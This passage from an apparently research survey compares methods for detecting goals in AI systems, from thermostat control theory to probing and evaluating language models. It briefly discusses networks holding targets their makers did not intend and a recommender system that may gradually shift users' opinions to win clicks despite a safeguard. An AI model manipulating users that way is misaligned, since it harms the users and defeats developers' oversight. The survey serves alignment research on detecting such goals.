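Virgo and colleagues would object that the observer supplies the good set. In their example, a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees also keeps it between 10 and 30, and nothing in the thermostat's physics makes either range the correct one.

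An integrator leaves the observer less freedom in assigning a goal, because the room returns to one particular temperature after every constant disturbance. But physics doesn't determine whether that temperature is the right one. If a faulty heater always returns a room to 35 degrees, its designer would say that it is failing to reach 20, while a stranger might say that it is succeeding at 35. By the test, the heater's goal is 35 degrees. This is useful to anyone looking for goals that a network's makers didn't intend, because they already know the makers' intentions and need to find the network's actual target.

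*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further, arguing that no measure of goal-directedness is objective because each one shows only how well some formal model fits a system. That is too pessimistic about simple feedback loops. The claim that the heater regulates candles also fits its behaviour, but it fails once someone lights a candle. The paper is more persuasive about complicated goals. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each extra detail defines a slightly different goal, and no finite set of experiments could rule out every alternative.

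### Does a goal require a plan?

The heater lacks most of what Altair and Wentworth's standard for agent structure requires. It doesn't search for ways to reach its target or represent one outcome as better than another. A system can also have a target without storing it anywhere. In the simple model of bacterial chemotaxis, the activity level the cell returns to depends on the speeds of two enzymes, and no molecule represents that level.

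Chalmers proposes that researchers build systems to log an AI's goals and judgements as it works. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An integrator has nothing like that judgement, which connects an action to its expected result.

An integrator and a planner behave differently when the usual method stops working. If the radiator breaks, an integrator keeps increasing its heating signal to no effect, while a planner might light a fire. Evidence that a network contains an integrator therefore supports the narrow prediction that the network will keep correcting one variable in one way.

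On the other hand, a network might plan without storing its goal in any recognisable form. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cites research on mice whose brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal was. If networks work similarly, a researcher who looks only for represented goals could miss others that matter.

### How much should a positive result count?

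The converse fallacy is a mistake in deductive logic, but a wet street is still some evidence of rain. How strong the evidence is depends on how often streets are wet when it hasn't rained. Likewise, if T is the hypothesis that some variable is a target of the network, and E is what the researcher finds, Bayes' rule gives

odds of T after E = odds of T before E × P(E | T) / P(E | not T).

The internal model principle constrains only P(E | T), the probability of finding an internal model in a network that has the target. If the network met the theorem's conditions exactly and the search never missed a model, this probability would be 1. The theorem doesn't limit P(E | not T), the probability of finding such a model in a network without that target.

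The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the researcher starts out 10% confident that the variable is a target.

| Finding | P(E \| T) | P(E \| not T) | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of the disturbance, somewhere in the network | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% |
| A model whose input is the variable's error and whose removal ruins regulation of that variable | 0.6 | 0.02 | 77% |
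| No model of the disturbance | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4% |

Finding a model somewhere in a network is very weak evidence that the network has the target, because many networks without the target would also contain a model. The second finding is harder to obtain but is much stronger evidence, because it would rarely occur by chance.

The probability of finding a model of a common signal in a network that has no target, P(E | not T), can be very high. When MacMillan and Ouellette analysed a copy of GraphCast with random weights, they again found patterns that rose and fell with the day and the seasons, because the weather data do. Finding a daily rhythm in a network that receives weather data is therefore almost no evidence that the network has a target. Pretraining rewards language models for predicting text about nearly everything, so they too are likely to model many processes that they never regulate.

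P(E | T) is also partly subjective. The figure of 0.8 depends on an assumption about how competently a network with the target would pursue it, because a network that regulated badly might not have a model. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the probability of a policy given a reward is undefined without a probability for each planner.

Finally, the calculation concerns only targets. A planner that holds a room at 20 degrees and a plain integrator that does the same might be equally likely to contain a disturbance model connected to the room's error. If so, finding one does not change the odds between them. To tell them apart, the researcher would need a different test, such as disabling the radiator to see how each responds.

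## How else can goals and agency be detected?

Researchers have devised several other tests for goals and agency, most of which treat the system as a black box. Some only require watching the system, while others require changing its surroundings, its training or what it knows.

### Disturb the variable

William Powers's *test for the controlled variable* starts with a guess about which variable a system keeps near a target value. The experimenter disturbs that variable and compares how far it moves with the distance expected from physics if the system did nothing. A variable that moves the full distance isn't under control. If it moves much less, the experimenter checks whether the system's own actions are opposing the disturbance, and whether the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.

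Powers demonstrated the idea with two rubber bands knotted together. A volunteer holds one end and tries to keep the knot over a dot while the demonstrator pulls on the other end. Each pull should drag the knot away, but the volunteer's hand moves the opposite way and the knot stays near the dot.

Suppose the sunshine in the room strengthens from d = 1 to d = 2. Without a controller, the room would warm by one degree. With the proportional controller, whose gain is 9, it warms by 0.1 degrees, and with the integral controller it returns to its old temperature. Both controllers pass, although the proportional controller has no internal model.

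The feedforward controller also resists this disturbance because it measures the sunlight. To reveal that the controller is feedforward, the experimenter needs a disturbance it can't measure, such as a computer that produces enough heat to warm the room by half a degree. The controller doesn't compensate for this heat, so the room warms by the full half degree.

Guessing the variable is the hard part. A chess move may threaten a piece, strengthen the player's hold on the centre or set a trap, and an opponent can't easily tell which the player intended.

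Even in a simple task, it can be hard to tell which variable a person is controlling. In one experiment, two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down a screen. They might have been controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target, or the angle of the line joining them. Moving the cursor and target further apart horizontally changes the angle but not the vertical distance, and both people tracked less accurately when the gap was wider. A simulated tracker that controlled the angle reproduced this decline with a squared correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.51 for one that controlled the distance. But a distance tracker that ignored small errors could also match the decline if the researchers chose a suitable error threshold for each gap.

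### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between ways of predicting what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The physical stance is better for a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. The intentional stance is useful for a chess program. Dennett holds that this usefulness justifies attributing goals to a system, much as Virgo and colleagues attribute beliefs to a thermostat.

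Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* chooses whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g the same average over all the agents. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

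P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its move based only on its last move and what was directly in front of it. With 24 such situations and four moves, there are 4²⁴ fixed rules, or about 280 trillion.

| Behaviour | Favoured explanation | Approximate odds |
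|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as strong evidence of an agent, because a simple device would be very unlikely to get there at all. The random walk shows a weakness of the method, which has to divide all the probability between the two explanations even though neither fits the walk well.

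The answer also depends heavily on which agents are considered. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned toward another. If each agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favored the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the odds favored the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one.

A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("heat when the room is too cold") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the room near the set temperature"). AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, has so many weights that describing it as a device takes much longer than saying "it wants to win at Go". Yet the network can play well by reacting to the current board without searching ahead. Most competent networks would probably look like agents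 because a goal would likewise be the shorter description, whatever their internal structure.

### Would the system adapt?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it wanted to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a test like Orseau's could classify the rock as an agent, because such a test uses only the system's actual behavior. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

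Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse chooses a direction, but it slips and goes the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and by choosing left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change should switch. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would not.

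Further experiments can separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithms are correct under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy after a change.

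A thermostat is not an agent by this criterion, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a trained policy with frozen weights generally doesn't meet the criterion, unlike the training process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

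The integral controller fails too, despite its internal model. It follows the same rule whether its actuator weakens or someone reverses its wires.

Networks that can learn while their weights stay fixed are harder to classify. The network controlling OpenAI's cube-turning hand inferred the size of its cube during an episode, and a user can tell a language model that the controls are reversed. The researcher's definition of a policy determines whether such a network has changed its policy or applied the same policy to new information.

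The criterion can reveal goals that designers thought they had ruled out. A system that recommends online content might get more clicks by gradually changing its users' opinions. One proposed safeguard is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such models from past clicks. If people responded to recommendations differently, both the model and the policy the system learned would be different. By the causal criterion, the system may therefore still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

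The results depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the real goal, the algorithm labels the variables that directly affect it as goals instead. It can also merge two agents that share a goal, such as a robot and the person it is helping.

### How well does a goal predict the choices?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is a matter of degree. It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than chance does. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For an environment whose state the agent can see,

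MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, a_t is its action in state s_t, and n is the number of available actions. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The policy π_β is a prediction of how something pursuing U would behave, and β sets how reliably it pursues U. For a single decision, π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. Of the policies that achieve a given level of success, π_β is the most random, which is why the name includes "maximum entropy".

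Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A thermostat that always makes the better of two choices gets the same score per decision, so it easily passes the test.

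The measure has two useful properties. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for goals about anything it can't affect. GraphCast would therefore score zero for any goal about the weather, however accurately it models hurricanes. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative when a system does worse than chance would fix this.

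If the goal is unknown, a researcher can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell, because more policies could now succeed and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The search still found a high score for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest goal squares, which fitted the agent's behaviour better than the official goal did.

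The search needs limits, because a broad enough class always contains a function that rewards exactly what the system does. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. A score also applies only to the situations in which the researcher measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early decision sends them to different parts of the environment.

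MEG also can't reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the intermediate variable scores at least as high as the outcome. If a heater affects people's comfort only through the room's temperature, its score for temperature will be at least as high as its score for comfort. Kenton's experiments could separate the two by cutting the link between temperature and comfort.

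*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises conceptual and technical objections to MEG. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents, instead of relying on explanations in human terms.

### Scramble what the system knows

The tests above require someone to propose a goal, or at least the variables it might concern. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) avoids this by considering only one goal, the system's continued existence.

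A system may have plenty of information about its environment, in the sense that their states are correlated, without needing any of it. *Semantic information* is the part that the system needs to keep existing. To measure it, a researcher scrambles the correlations, waits for a chosen time and checks how much the system's *viability* has fallen. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as the negative of the entropy of the system's state, because a living thing has to stay within a narrow range of states. If V is viability, the value of the information is

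ΔV = V(unscrambled) − V(scrambled).

Swapping rocks between fields barely affects how many are still intact a year later, so rocks have almost no semantic information. The same is true of a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air. But birds that have hidden food for the winter are more likely to die if someone moves them to an unfamiliar forest, because they no longer know where any food is.

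The amount of semantic information is the smallest number of bits that the system can keep without losing viability. In a simple simulation, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle place knowing exactly where the food is. This knowledge takes log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.32. But the agent can eat food that is one place away without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places, which takes about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits don't affect its survival.

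Information can also have a negative value. If an agent knows where the food is and moves away from it, scrambling its information would help it survive.

*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the method to simulated foragers, measuring their viability by lifespan. Making the foragers' sensors less reliable had little effect on lifespan up to a threshold, beyond which lifespan fell steadily as they lost more information.

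Scrambling a thermostat's information about the room doesn't make the thermostat fall apart any sooner, so a thermostat on its own fails the test. But if the researcher treats the heated house as the system and the weather as its environment, scrambling the information would make the indoor temperature vary more, which lowers viability, so the house would pass. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the result depends on the timescale and on where the observer draws the boundary. They suggest choosing the boundary and timescale that give the most semantic information, which might locate agents automatically, but they leave this for future work.

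Survival is also the wrong goal for most trained networks, because the file that stores a network's weights lasts just as long whether the network performs well or badly. A researcher could instead measure viability by time on target, but would then have to guess the target.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

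GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R_c is the best possible performance for a system with the same abilities. A model that does a task badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

In one task, the model was given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers had it measure a single block as a separate task, then simulated which blocks it would have chosen if it had measured them all as carefully as that one. For example, if random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's actual towers 16.5, then GD = (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

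Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1 (full goal-directedness) on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them.

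The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking is out of date.

The method measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that took too few measurements because its training had rewarded finishing quickly would score low, even though it was pursuing a different goal effectively. The method also assumes that models try harder on the small tasks used to measure their abilities than on the large ones.

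Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a map of the grid from inside a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. The map was only roughly accurate. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1%. Depending on grid size, the nonlinear probe labelled the true goal square as the goal 83% to 99% of the time, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too.

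On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map. But the real grid predicted the moves slightly better overall, with about 87% of them optimal, which weakens the evidence that the map guided the model. The map did better only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, which makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

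The probes also found traces of a plan. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model began its written reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% during the reasoning.

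These results don't show that the model used the information. When Arghal and colleagues edited a single layer at the places where their probes had worked, the model's choices didn't change. Edits had an effect only when they covered every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or just before the model gave its move. The Sokoban experiments by Bush and colleagues gave much stronger evidence of use, because editing a network's planned route usually changed the route it took.

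### How the tests compare

The table compares these methods with the seven-step internal model test. "Thermostat" means the simple on-off kind unless the table says otherwise.

| Test | Must someone guess the goal first? | Does it need retraining or intervention? | Does it read internals? | Does a thermostat pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model test | Yes, the regulated variable | Yes, on the disturbance, the plant and the network | Yes | Only one with an integrator |
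| Controlled variable | Yes | Yes, on the variable | No | Yes |
| Agent or device | A list of possible goals | No | No | Borderline |
| Causal criterion | No, but someone must choose the variables | Yes, and often retraining | No | Only together with its designers |
| MEG | A goal or a class of goals | No, but it needs access to the environment | No | Yes |
| Semantic information | No, if the goal is survival | Yes, on the system's information | No | Only if the system includes the house |
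| Everitt and colleagues | Yes, the instructions state it | No, but it needs separate tests of ability | No | Yes, since it has no unused ability |
| Arghal and colleagues | Yes, the goal square | Only to check whether the model uses the map | Yes | No, it has no map to decode |

A thermostat most easily passes tests that only require behaviour to fit a goal. It does worst on tests that require a flexible response to new circumstances. The internal model test falls in between, because an integrator adjusts to new disturbances but can't find new ways to reach its target.

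None of these tests can find a goal without some information supplied in advance. The causal criterion comes closest for trained networks, but it still requires a list of variables, and it usually identifies the goals of the training process rather than those of the finished network.

### Combining them with the internal model test

It makes sense to run Powers's test first, because the internal model test needs a candidate for the regulated variable. Before looking inside the network, a researcher could disturb many variables and keep only those that move much less than physics predicts. The internal model test would then show whether the network resists the disturbance with a stored model of it or just with a high gain.

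The same internal model can serve opposite goals, a weakness that Kenton's criterion would help address. Suppose a researcher reverses the heater in the sunny room and retrains the network. The new network could keep the same integrator but would have to reverse the sign of its command. If the temperature stays on target after retraining, but other previously steady variables do not stay steady, temperature is probably what the training process selects for. The original network, with its weights frozen, might still have a different target.

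Scrambling could replace the crude step of removing the internal model. Removing a component may damage the network's other functions, whereas scrambling swaps stored values between two copies of the network, leaving both intact but with the wrong values. In the sunny room, the integral controller should store the value 1. If it receives the value 0 from a copy in a room without sun, the temperature rises about 0.55 degrees above target before it recovers.

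Partial scrambling would also show how detailed the model needs to be. If sunshine has four equally common strengths, the stored value carries two bits of information. But if confusing two of the strengths never pushes the room outside its acceptable range, only 1.5 of those bits matter.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. Searching all hidden states could easily produce accidental matches. The internal model test could narrow the search to the states that receive a particular error and affect the commands. Researchers would still have to exclude states that merely copy the network's next action, because almost any policy would score highly on a utility function based on those states.

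Disabling the radiator distinguishes a planner from a plain integrator, and Orseau's method could use the result to estimate the odds that the network is an agent rather than a device. The researcher would add the integrator found in the network to the list of possible devices, then compare how well the device and agent explanations predict what the network does without a working radiator.

Finally, Everitt's tests of ability would make a negative result easier to interpret. A language model that controls a building's heating might leave a persistent error because it can't work out the right setting, or because it isn't trying to. The researcher could ask it to read the thermometer and calculate the setting as separate tasks. If it does both well but the building stays too cold, lack of ability is a less likely explanation, which gives the researcher more reason to doubt that the set temperature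 is its target.
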